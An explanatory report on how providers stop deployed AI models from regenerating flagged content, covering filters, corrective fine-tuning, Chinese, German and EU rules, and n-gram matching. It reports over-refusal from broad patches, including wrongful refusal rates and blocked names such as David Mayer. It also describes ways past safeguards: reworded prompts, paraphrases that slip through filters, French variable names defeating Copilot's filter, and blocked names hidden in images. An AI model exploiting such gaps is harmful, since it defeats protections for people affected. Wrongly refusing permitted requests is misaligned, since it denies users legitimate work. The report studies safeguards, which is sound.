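# Stopping a deployed AI model from generating flagged content again: filters, corrective training and how well they work

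## What does it mean to stop a model from generating something again?

Generative AI models are computer programs that produce text, images or other content in response to a request, called a prompt. Companies offer them to the public in chat services and apps, and the models occasionally produce something harmful or unlawful, such as instructions for making a weapon, a false accusation against a living person, or a sexual image of someone who did not consent to it. When a user, monitor, court or regulator identifies such content, it becomes a flagged output, and the provider (the company that runs the service) may have to stop the model from producing it again. For example, the Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) would have given providers three months to prevent "repeat generation", but none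 of the draft's 21 articles defines that phrase.

A patch is any change a provider makes after release to stop a known failure. The word comes from ordinary software, where an engineer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and run the program again to confirm that the fix worked. Generative models are harder to fix, and it is harder to confirm that a fix worked.

### Why there is no stored answer to delete

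Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Engineers call this decoding. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusted by training the model on a large body of text. Image models work differently, but they also generate each picture anew from their weights and some randomness.

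A flagged answer is therefore one draw among many possible ones, and erasing the conversation from the provider's servers does not change the probability of any answer. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that an engineer can find and delete an entry in a database, but nobody can cleanly locate a single piece of information in a model's weights. They add that models do memorise some of their training text exactly or almost exactly, and in that sense some outputs are "in" the model. Even these outputs have no separate entry that an engineer could delete.

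A model's answers are partly random, so how often a prompt fails matters more than the result of a single try, which reveals little about that rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around safeguards. When Llama-3.1-8B was set to always choose the most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were randomly sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

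Another model judged the answers in this experiment, and its errors add up over so many draws. If it wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, those errors alone would flag about 63% of the requests. The lower figure for Olmo makes such a high error rate unlikely, but the exact percentages are still somewhat uncertain. The experiment more firmly supports the practical lesson that a provider can't show a failure is gone by retyping the reported prompt once and getting a refusal.

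### The parts of a deployed system

A chat service is a chain of programs, and the model is only one of them. The provider can change any program in the chain.

The request first goes through the input filter, a separate check that can block it before it reaches the model. The simplest filters check requests against a list. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) includes blocklists and hash-matching among the company's guardrails; hash-matching compares a short digital fingerprint of a file with those of known files. A more flexible filter uses a classifier, a model trained to sort text or images into allowed and disallowed. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a classifier that labels each prompt safe or unsafe and scores it for each category of harm. The application around it then decides whether to let the prompt through, block it, ask the user to clarify, or send it to a larger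 model or a human reviewer. A consumer chatbot and a research tool may set different thresholds on the same scores. A provider can patch an input filter by adding an entry to a list, training the classifier on new examples or lowering the score at which it blocks.

A request that passes goes to the model together with the system instructions, which the developer writes and which accompany every conversation. A patch here may be just one sentence telling the model to avoid a subject. Adding it takes almost no work, but Bogen and colleagues describe the method as generally imprecise, and it may not work in a given case.

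A provider can also change the model's weights, usually by training it further. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, describes fine-tuning as training a model on additional data to adapt it to a specific task. When the provider chooses those data to remove a known failure, the process is called corrective fine-tuning, or "optimization training" in Chinese rules. Because the same weights produce every answer, a change that makes one answer less likely will also shift others. It may improve the model's answers to harmful prompts that nobody has reported, and it may worsen its answers to harmless ones.

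A provider can forbid particular continuations during decoding without changing the model's weights. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this to keep models from reciting their training text. Before the software adds a token, the tool checks whether that token would complete a sequence of a set length that also occurs in the training data. If so, the tool sets the token's probability to zero, and the software draws another. The model still finishes its answer, but without the forbidden sequence.

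The output filter comes last and checks the answer before the user sees it. It can use the same lists and classifiers as the input filter, but it examines what the model produced, regardless of how the prompt was worded.

Real systems combine these parts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a system in which a language model first checks each image request against company policy, a monitor then checks all text and pictures in the request, and the same monitor checks the finished image before it reaches the user. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts its staff had designed to produce forbidden images. With the image model GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. If every blocked prompt would otherwise have led to a forbidden image, the safeguards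 stopped about 95% of such images. These proportions varied greatly by subject. For sexual images, only 10.4% of prompts led to a harmless image and the safeguards blocked 89.1%, so nearly all the protection in that category came from the checks around the model.

For text, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's Astra model: trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and later review of conversations to detect misuse. The review cannot recall an answer that a user has already read, but it can alert the provider to failures. Bengio and colleagues call this layering defence-in-depth. The layers are combined so that one may catch what another has missed.

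Most of these changes are forms of suppression. They make an output unlikely or hide it from the user, but the model keeps the knowledge or ability to produce it, which affects how long a patch lasts. Bogen and colleagues classify both filters and most further training as suppression, and distinguish them from removing material from the training data.

### Four readings of "again"

Suppose a chatbot falsely writes that a town councillor went to prison for bribery. She complains, and the provider promises that it will not happen again. This promise can mean four different things.

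In the narrowest sense, stopping a model from generating something again means that it will not produce exactly the same text. A computer can check this by comparing two strings, but the comparison will miss a copy that differs by even a comma.

A broader definition also includes near copies, in which a synonym or a punctuation mark has changed but any reader would recognise the sentence. Testing for near copies requires a similarity threshold. Ippolito and colleagues used BLEU, a standard measure that scores the overlap of word sequences between two texts from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy. They chose this threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may count too many cases or too few. They also found that a model blocked from exact repetition often produces near copies without being prompted to, for example by writing "&" for "and".

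"Again" can also mean producing the same content in response to a reworded request. Another user asks whether the councillor has ever been in trouble with the law, and the chatbot makes the same accusation in entirely new words. A string comparison may find nothing in common between the two answers, so a person or a classifier has to judge what they mean. This is probably the sense of "again" that matters to the councillor, since either wording harms her reputation equally.

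The widest reading covers other content of the same kind, such as the chatbot accusing the councillor of fraud instead or inventing a conviction for her neighbour. To prevent this, the provider has to describe a whole category of content, and people disagree about what belongs in such categories. Copyright is a clear example. Bogen and colleagues point out that American courts ask whether two works are "substantially similar", and that no formula lets a computer settle this for every work. A technique that suppresses imitations of one picture of Mickey Mouse may not work on another picture of him, let alone on a different character.

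### The repeat rate

The readings differ in which outputs count as a repeat. Call the set of those outputs H. It may hold one sentence, or every false criminal accusation that a chatbot could write. The repeat rate R is then

R = Σₓ q(x) · p(H | x)

where the sum runs over all prompts x, q(x) is the share of all requests that consist of prompt x, and p(H | x) is the probability that the answer to x falls in H. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this last quantity a prompt's elicitation probability.

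The parts of the system affect the formula through p(H | x), which is the product of three probabilities: that x passes the input filter, that the model then produces something in H, and that this output passes the output filter. If the input filter lets a prompt through half the time, the model responds to it with something in H once in a hundred times, and the output filter misses one such response in ten, then p(H | x) is 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 2,000. System instructions, fine-tuning and blocks at the decoding step all act on the second factor.

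"Never again" is a very demanding promise for a popular service, even on a fairly narrow reading, because a small repeat rate still produces failures when there are many requests. At a repeat rate of one in a million and a million requests a day, the provider should expect one repeat a day, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a repeat rate of about one in a hundred million.

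The formula also shows why blocking the reported prompt may achieve little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people request a certain piece of forbidden content in 200 equally common wordings, and the model produces it 1% of the time for each wording. Counting only these requests, q(x) is 1/200 for every wording and R is 1%. If a user reports one wording and the provider blocks it completely, R falls only to 0.995%, so in 100,000 such requests the content still appears about 995 times instead of 1,000. If everyone who meets the block tries one of the other wordings, R returns to 1%. A patch that halved the failure rate for all 200 wordings would remove half the repeats, although the reported prompt would still sometimes produce the content.

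Real wordings vary in risk. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 harmful requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. When they asked the model Phi-4 for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that chance at about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. In the toy case, if the reported wording failed 20% of the time and the other 199 still failed 1% of the time, blocking it would remove about 9% of the repeats. Reports probably lean towards such high-risk wordings, because a user has to receive a bad answer before reporting it. But a rare wording can be just as risky and go unreported for a long time.

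### Measuring a patch and its cost

Nobody outside the provider knows q(x), and the provider knows it only for the past. Researchers therefore usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test requests written to elicit disallowed content that succeed. This differs from the repeat rate because real users don't send those requests in the same proportions as the test does, a warning OpenAI attaches to its image figures. The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers with ten attempts got past the safeguards of leading models of 2024 and 2025 about half the time in tests of prompt injection, which means feeding a model text designed to circumvent its safeguards. If the attempts were independent, the same models would have a success rate under 7% for a single attempt.

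A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing every request. The usual side effect of an overly broad patch is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) reports a test in which an OpenAI classifier checked both the inputs and the outputs of a Llama model. The classifier gave some protection, but one automated attack method still succeeded more than half the time, and refusals rose markedly on XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal.

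Blocking slightly more disallowed content can mean wrongly refusing many more permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) covers an earlier image generator, which the company tested on conversations from people it had recruited to probe the safeguards. With filters alone, 4.5% of the disallowed requests got through and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of the permitted ones. When the chat model could also refuse requests itself, only 2.9% of the disallowed requests got through, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Ordinary users send far fewer borderline requests than these testers did, so wrongful refusals would be rarer in daily use. But they also send far more harmless requests, so a poorly targeted fix could still block many of them.

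A report that a provider has fixed a problem therefore means little unless it defines the problem and includes figures for both kinds of error. Readers need to know how much of H the patch covers, over how many prompts, and how much it interferes with harmless use.

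## What do laws and courts require, and by when?

Article 15 of the draft rules that the Chinese central government published in April 2023 required providers to filter content that broke the rules, whether they discovered it themselves or learned of it from a user. They also had to keep the model from generating it again "through such methods as optimization training within three months". The article set no separate deadline for filtering and didn't specify when the three months began, though the day of the discovery or the report seems the natural starting point.

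Training was only an example of a permitted method, so a provider could perhaps have met the duty with unlearning or new system instructions. A filter alone would not have been enough, because Article 15 required prevention as well as filtering.

The duty also applied to content that broke any requirement of the draft, including Article 4's requirement that generated content be "true and accurate". A wrong date in a biography would therefore have triggered the same three-month deadline as a call to terrorism. Because language models often make factual mistakes, a popular service would soon have faced thousands of these deadlines at once.

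Article 13 added an overlapping duty with no deadline. When a provider learned that its model had infringed someone's privacy, reputation or rights in their likeness, it had to stop generating the content and keep the harm from spreading. The town councillor whom a chatbot falsely accuses of bribery could have relied on both articles.

### What changed in the final Chinese rules

Seven Chinese agencies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the final rules in July 2023, which took effect on 15 August. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has an English translation, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Article 14 now contains the duty to correct a model. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly take measures such as stopping its generation, stopping its transmission and removing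 it. It must also make corrections through measures "such as model optimization training" and report to the authorities.

*Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (Luo, Dan and Ponder, 2023) lists the three-month requirement among the provisions the agencies removed. The duty also changed in other ways.

The final article applies only to "illegal content", no longer to everything that falls short of the rules. Providers must now take effective measures to increase accuracy, so an ordinary factual error probably doesn't trigger Article 14. The boundary is still unclear because, as Luo and colleagues point out, neither the Measures nor other Chinese regulations clearly define illegal content. They suggest that the authorities may have left several provisions vague on purpose.

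The final text also drops the phrase "repeat generation". The draft required that the content not appear again, but the final text only requires the provider to act. A provider that promptly retrains its model has therefore arguably complied with Article 14 even if the model later produces the same content. The provider still bears the responsibility of a producer of online content under Article 9, and each new illegal output that it discovers triggers the Article 14 duties again.

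The final rule is stricter than the draft in one respect, because it adds a duty to report the content to the authorities. At least on paper, a provider can no longer fix a serious failure without telling them.

The agencies also softened the penalties. Where no other law applied, the draft provided for fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if a provider refused to make corrections or the case was serious. The final Measures contain no fine of their own and instead refer to the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws do not apply, authorities can issue warnings, criticize the provider publicly, order it to correct the problem within a set period, or suspend the service. A correction order can reintroduce a deadline, but the authority sets it case by case.

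Article 15 of the final Measures requires providers to set up a portal for user complaints, publish time limits for their responses and tell people the outcome. Each provider chooses its own time limits, and it can respond to a complaint quickly without quickly repairing the model.

### How the Chinese standard tests a model

Neither version of the rules explains how to check a correction, but a technical standard includes numbers. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released an early version, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, which has been in effect since 1 November 2025.

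Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial violations, the rights of individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Providers are to prepare several collections of material for filtering and testing, and keep them up to date:

| Material | Minimum size | Update at least |
|---|---|---|
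| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, covering 17 of the risks | weekly |
| Test questions for generated content | 2,000, covering all 31 risks | monthly |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | monthly |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | monthly |

To test a model, assessors draw at least 1,000 of the 2,000 content questions at random and check the answers both by hand and with keywords or classifiers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They also draw at least 300 questions from each of the two refusal banks. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of those it ought to answer.

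The 90% threshold applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing. A provider whose model fails therefore can't pass by adding an output filter and has to improve the model's own answers. This is unusual, since most safety figures that companies publish are for the whole system with its filters on.

The threshold is a poor test of whether a particular failure has stopped, because a single flagged output barely changes the average. The bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, so a random draw of 1,000 from a bank of the minimum size would include about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. The refusal test has the same weakness. With the minimum of 20 questions per risk in a bank of 500, a model that never refused questions about one risk would still refuse 96% overall if it refused all the others.

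In a separate clause, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China require providers to deal promptly with safety problems that monitoring finds after release. Providers must also improve the model by targeted fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) or other methods. This is the closest remaining provision to the draft's Article 15, but it has no three-month deadline. Assessors check compliance by reading the provider's monitoring logs and its records of how it handled problems. The reference method doesn't include retrying the reported prompt or a reworded version of it.

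For training, the standard suggests collecting questions that make the model produce risky answers, using them to improve the model, then testing it again. It doesn't require the second test to use questions kept out of the training. A model could therefore pass by learning to refuse the questions in the bank, while other wordings of the same requests still worked. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this danger if the added questions are really new. Providers must also repeat their safety assessment after important updates, but the standard doesn't specify whether a small corrective training run counts as important.

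These numbers differ in legal weight. GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, and the sizes of the question banks and the refusal thresholds are in an appendix marked "for reference", while the 90% threshold is in the main text. The standard may matter more in practice than "recommended" suggests, because it supports the registration procedure for services that can influence public opinion. TC260 described the 2024 version as basic requirements that providers must follow, and told them to submit an assessment report when they registered. However, the editors of the English translation of the 2025 standard doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts, given that Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

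### Enforcement in China in 2025 and 2026

Chinese regulators have punished providers for weak safeguards. MLex's *Chinese AI platform penalized for cybersecurity lapses, illegal content* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the internet regulator in Chongqing penalised the operator of an AI platform whose chat function had generated prohibited material. The regulator faulted the operator for lacking the required security and content moderation systems and for failing to block banned information.

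Other cases concerned different duties. In April 2026 the CAC warned three ByteDance services, the video apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, and penalised the people responsible. The reason was missing labels on AI-generated content, according to AsiaOne's *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling*.

The same month, the CAC began a national campaign against the misuse of AI, and weak content review was among its first targets. By July, the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, the regulator announced in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Regulators in Zhejiang province had providers improve their systems' ability to judge meaning and carry out frequent regression testing, which means rerunning old test cases after each change to see whether an earlier failure has come back.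 Of the announced measures, regression testing is the closest to a check for repeat generation. The e-commerce company Alibaba improved its digital fingerprint matching and keyword blocking, which mainly catch material that someone has already identified.

In the second phase, Beijing's regulators directed platforms to upgrade their review systems to better detect new variants of banned material, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Large platforms also expanded their databases of known violations, and chatbot services such as Doubao and Qwen tightened their review of training data and answers. By September, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and taken action against over 49,000 accounts. These totals describe the cleanup of websites and accounts, not how often any model still produces the material.

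None of these announcements mentions a provider being punished because flagged output came back after an attempted fix. Authorities may have applied the rules this way without publicity, but there is no public case from which a provider could learn how many repeats an authority would tolerate, or how similar they could be to the flagged output.

### German injunctions and the "core" of an infringement

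German courts use injunctions to address a model generating flagged content again. An injunction forbids a defendant to repeat an act, and the court can fine the defendant up to €250,000 for each breach.

Under the German doctrine of *Kerntheorie*, or core theory, an injunction also covers later acts that differ in detail but share the characteristic core of the original infringement. If a court forbids a provider to spread the claim that the councillor went to prison for bribery, an answer that she "served time for taking kickbacks" would very probably break the order. An invented conviction for drunk driving would probably be a new infringement, and she would have to go to court again.

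The doctrine was developed for people and companies, who can usually recognise when they are repeating themselves. A chatbot provider has to build this judgement into a filter or a training run, and it learns only afterwards whether a court agrees. German courts fine a defendant for a breach only if the defendant was at fault, so a provider could argue in its defence that it had taken every reasonable precaution and that the repeat was a rare accident. It is still unclear how well the filter or training must work for this argument to succeed.

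The Hamburg Regional Court applied this kind of order to a chatbot in 2025, when it issued an interim injunction against Elon Musk's company xAI. The company's chatbot, Grok, had written on the social network X that the campaign group Campact received its funding from taxpayers. The court treated the statement as xAI's own because Grok had posted it from the company's account, so an answer in a private chat is a somewhat different case.

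How much a provider must catch depends partly on whether the statements are its own or other people's. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed national courts to order a platform to remove posts equivalent to an unlawful one. Such orders can cover only posts similar enough for the platform to find with automated tools, without assessing each one independently. This limit protects companies that host what others have written, so a chatbot's provider may not be able to rely on it if courts treat the chatbot's answers as the provider's own words.

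In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that these answers infringed copyright, and that the model itself did too because it had memorised the lyrics. The judgment was open to appeal.

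The finding about the model could matter more for patches than the finding about the answers, because if holding the lyrics in a model's weights is itself unlawful, no form of suppression is a complete remedy. The provider would then need to remove the lyrics, replace the model or buy a licence. The reasoning depends on actual memorisation, so it doesn't easily apply to a false accusation that a model generates without having memorised it.

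### Complaints about false statements under data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. A company that receives such a request must tell the person within one month what it has done. In complicated cases it can take two more months, for a maximum of three, the same as the Chinese draft proposed.

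The Austrian privacy group noyb has tested this right against OpenAI. In 2024 it complained on behalf of a public figure for whom ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could block answers containing his name, which would also suppress everything else about him. In 2025 noyb filed a second complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. It asked Norway's data-protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it no longer produced inaccurate results.

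The complaints show that correction is a poor fit for language models. A model has no entry for a birth date that its provider could change, and blocking the person's name hides the error without correcting it. The block also prevents true answers about the person and anyone who shares the name. But the right to correction covers the false information however it is worded, so a patch that stops only the reported wording would clearly not satisfy it.

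### Bans and removal duties for sexual images

From 2 December 2026, the EU will ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The bans are part of an amendment to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and follow a scandal over sexual images that people made with Grok.

A ban of this kind covers a whole category of images from its first day, so a provider needs working safeguards before anyone reports a picture, and a patch for one flagged image does little towards compliance. It is less clear how strong those safeguards must be. Some forbidden images got through in OpenAI's tests of its image system, and probably no current system would block them all. Authorities will therefore have to decide which precautions were good enough, much as German courts do when they ask about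 fault.

The United States has a much faster rule, but it applies to hosting images rather than generating them. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, requires platforms that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act covers both real photographs and AI-generated forgeries. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies, which hash-matching is well suited to detecting.

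This duty applies to the platform. If someone generates such an image and posts it on a social network, the network has two days to take the post down. The removal provision doesn't require the company whose model made the image to prevent the next one, so a victim can have every copy of a picture removed while the same model produces a slightly different picture for another user. The short deadline is realistic because a platform can delete a file in minutes without changing how a model behaves.

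### Who must act, and how fast

The following table compares the rules. Few of them define "again", so the last column gives the reading that best fits each rule.

| Rule | Who must act | How fast | What counts as a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese draft, April 2023 (never in force) | Provider | Three months to prevent repeats; no deadline for the filter | Undefined; any content that broke the draft rules could trigger the duty |
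| Chinese Interim Measures, since August 2023 | Provider | Promptly | Undefined; the duty is to correct the model |
| Chinese standard GB/T 45654-2025 | Provider | Promptly after a problem is found | Any content within 31 risks, measured as an average |
| German injunction | The defendant, such as xAI or OpenAI | As soon as the order is enforceable | The same content in substance, including new wordings |
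| GDPR right to correction | Company responsible for the data | Without undue delay; reply within one month, or three in complicated cases | The same false information, however worded |
| EU bans on sexual images | Those who offer or use the AI system | From 2 December 2026, without waiting for a report | Anything in the banned category |
| US Take It Down Act | Platform hosting the image | 48 hours after a valid request | Known identical copies |

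The only rule with a deadline in hours covers identical copies, which a computer can find by comparing files. Rules that cover new wordings or whole categories of content mostly use words such as "promptly" and leave an authority or a court to decide how long that is. Lawmakers may have had good practical reasons for this, since the time a provider needs depends on the method. A provider can extend a blocklist within hours, but a training run and the tests after it take longer, so a fixed deadline that suits one method would be too generous or too strict for another.

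### Do output duties lead to overblocking?

The main argument for placing duties on providers is that they can change the model and check its answers before anyone reads them. The councillor can't see what a chatbot tells strangers about her, so she can't report each new version of the accusation. Her neighbours may believe it without posting it anywhere, and a law that only requires the removal of published content wouldn't cover their conversations with the chatbot.

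Critics reply that a provider facing penalties will block too much. De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profit organisations, made this argument about copyright in *From Upload to Output Filters*. She was responding to a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The draft would have committed developers to best efforts against overfitting (a model sticking too closely to its training data), to prevent outputs "identical or recognizably similar" to protected works. She read this as a possible demand for output filters.

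Her main point is that a filter has to block or allow text before anyone uses it. Copyright law permits some uses of protected works, such as parody and criticism, but whether an exception applies depends on what a person does with the text, so a filter can't determine this in advance. She adds that a chatbot usually shows its output to one person, and that existing takedown rules already apply if the user later publishes something unlawful. She also warns that "recognizably similar" is so vague that developers might block text that only imitates a style, which copyright doesn't protect.

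The argument about timing is convincing for parody and loose resemblance, but weaker for a complete song text, since a filter for long verbatim passages will catch few parodies. It is very weak for child sexual abuse material, because no later use could make such an image acceptable. The argument that outputs are private also fails for defamation, because a false accusation can damage someone's reputation with the person who reads it, even if that person never repeats it.

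Overblocking, or blocking harmless content, is still a problem, as OpenAI's tests of its earlier image generator showed. A law that punishes only harmful outputs gives providers little reason to avoid it, since users seldom complain to a regulator when a harmless request, such as one for a poem, is blocked.

Lawmakers can reduce the problem by also limiting wrongful refusals. The Chinese standard sets this limit at 5%, and its bank of questions that a model should answer includes questions about China's political system, history and culture. A cautious Chinese provider would be most tempted to refuse all questions on these subjects. The threshold stops a provider from passing the test with a model that refuses whenever a sensitive word appears. It doesn't protect free expression, because the answers must still respect the political limits in the list of risks.

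The final version of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, instead calls for "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. It drops the test of recognisable similarity and ties the duty to actual infringement, which answers part of De Cock's objection. Timing remains a problem, because a safeguard must still act before anyone knows how the user will use the text.

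## How well can a filter block content that is known word for word?

Repeats are easiest to prevent when the provider has a copy of what the model must not produce, such as song lyrics, a news article or a photograph. A filter can then compare each new output with the copy, and nobody has to judge what the output means. The filter may look for single words, longer word sequences or, in pictures, patterns of light and dark.

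### Blocking a name

A keyword filter is quick to update, but it blocks each entry on its list in every context.

In late 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the chatbot stopped mid-reply whenever certain names came up. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five of them: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. A hard-coded filter on the chatbot's output caused the interruptions. OpenAI's services for developers did not have this filter, so the names did not interrupt replies there.

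ChatGPT had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed misconduct at a company. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within the 28 days he had given it. Ars Technica suggests that this may have been the first of the name blocks. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor. OpenAI did not explain the other names. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the blocks as a way to avoid nuisance threats.

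A filter that blocks Hood's name stops almost every version of the false accusation against him, including wordings that nobody has reported, because nearly all of them have to name him. But it also blocks the true account, that he was a whistleblower.

A sixth blocked name, David Mayer, probably belongs to hundreds or thousands of people. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged this name by mistake, and lifted the block within days. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other names stayed blocked. The filter also let anyone interrupt a stranger's session by hiding a blocked name in a picture that the stranger then showed to ChatGPT.

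### Checking for copied word sequences

A filter for longer texts doesn't have to ban any single word, because a sequence of several words is usually distinctive. Engineers cut the text on file into all its overlapping sequences of n words or tokens, called n-grams. Suppose the text is the false sentence "The councillor went to prison for taking bribes" and n is 4. The filter then stores five sequences:

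- the councillor went to
- councillor went to prison
- went to prison for
- to prison for taking
- prison for taking bribes

A text has almost as many n-grams as words, so a plain list for millions of documents would be enormous. Engineers often use a Bloom filter instead, a compact structure that records which sequences are on file without storing the sequences themselves. It begins as a long row of zeros. For each n-gram, several fixed formulas calculate positions in the row, and the program writes a 1 at each of them. To check a new n-gram, the program calculates its positions in the same way. If any position still holds a 0, the sequence is certainly not on file. If they all hold a 1, it probably is, although other entries may have filled those positions by chance. The probability of such a false match is about

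(1 − e^(−kN/m))^k

for N stored sequences, m positions and k formulas. With ten positions per sequence and seven formulas, it is about 0.8%, and a novel of 80,000 words takes up only about 100 kilobytes. That error rate would be too high for a filter that withholds a whole answer after one match, since a harmless answer of 500 words would almost certainly trigger it. With 30 positions per sequence and 21 formulas, the chance of a false match in such an answer falls below 0.1%, and the novel still needs only about 300 kilobytes.

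A Bloom filter never misses a sequence stored in it, which makes a guarantee possible, but only for the stored sequences.

A provider can check finished answers or check each token during decoding. Ippolito and colleagues point out a drawback of rejecting finished answers: a model that assigns a memorised passage a probability close to 1 will produce it again at every attempt, and the user gets nothing. Their decoding tool, MemFree, avoids this by checking each token as it is generated, and it only has to look up the n-gram that ends with that token. The following table shows some steps for the sentence about the councillor, using words instead of tokens.

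| Text so far | Next word proposed | Last four words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The councillor went | to | the councillor went to | On file, so the software takes the next choice, "off" |
| The councillor went off to | prison | went off to prison | Not on file, allowed |
| The councillor went off to prison for | taking | to prison for taking | On file, so the software takes the next choice, "accepting" |
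| The councillor went off to prison for accepting | bribes | prison for accepting bribes | Not on file, allowed |

The finished sentence is "The councillor went off to prison for accepting bribes". It contains none of the five stored sequences, so the filter has worked as designed, but the accusation is unchanged. A freer paraphrase, such as "She served a jail sentence for corruption", would not trigger the filter at any step.

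A larger n causes fewer false alarms but lets more altered copies through. With n set to 4, the filter would block every sentence containing "went to prison for", one of the five sequences above, and many of those sentences are harmless. Ippolito and colleagues used ten tokens, or seven to eight English words. At that length, the sentence about the councillor contains only one or two n-grams, so changing a single word in the middle would get it past the filter. Matching is therefore much better suited to songs, articles and books than to a short false claim about a person.

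The method works at a large scale. Ippolito and colleagues built a 1.6-gigabyte filter for the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of training text. To save space, they included only sequences that occurred at least ten times, since models are most likely to memorise repeated text. A filter for every sequence would have needed 40.5 gigabytes.

They then had four models continue passages from the Pile with the filter on. On average, the continuations still had a BLEU similarity of about 0.6 to the original text, not far below the 0.75 threshold they used for a near copy, because the filter may change only about one token in ten. In 0.16% of the samples, the filtered text was noticeably closer to the original than the unfiltered text was.

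### Filters against copied code

Coding assistants were among the first products with a filter of this kind. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), users of Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, have been able to block suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code since June 2022. The filter ignores spaces and line breaks.

Ippolito and colleagues tested Copilot's filter with a famous function from the video game Quake. Copilot stopped before completing the function when they typed its usual opening, but when they gave the variables French names, it completed the function with French names throughout. A programmer who works in French could do this without trying to evade the filter. Sometimes the copied text passed the filter even when the prompt was unchanged, because Copilot made a small spelling error or changed the case of a letter.

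GitHub may have improved the filter since then. In its 2023 documentation, it promised to hide near matches as well (quoted in Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*). According to GitHub's current documentation, the filter compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with an index of every public repository on the site. GitHub updates this index only every few months, so the filter can miss recent code. Typically, less than 1% of suggestions match anything in the index.

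Users can also allow matches and receive a link to the original code and its licence. This is a sensible alternative to blocking when the licence permits reuse on certain conditions, but it would not help someone a chatbot has defamed.

### Matching pictures

An ordinary file fingerprint changes completely when one pixel changes, so it can only match identical files. Platforms find altered copies with perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints based on what a picture looks like.

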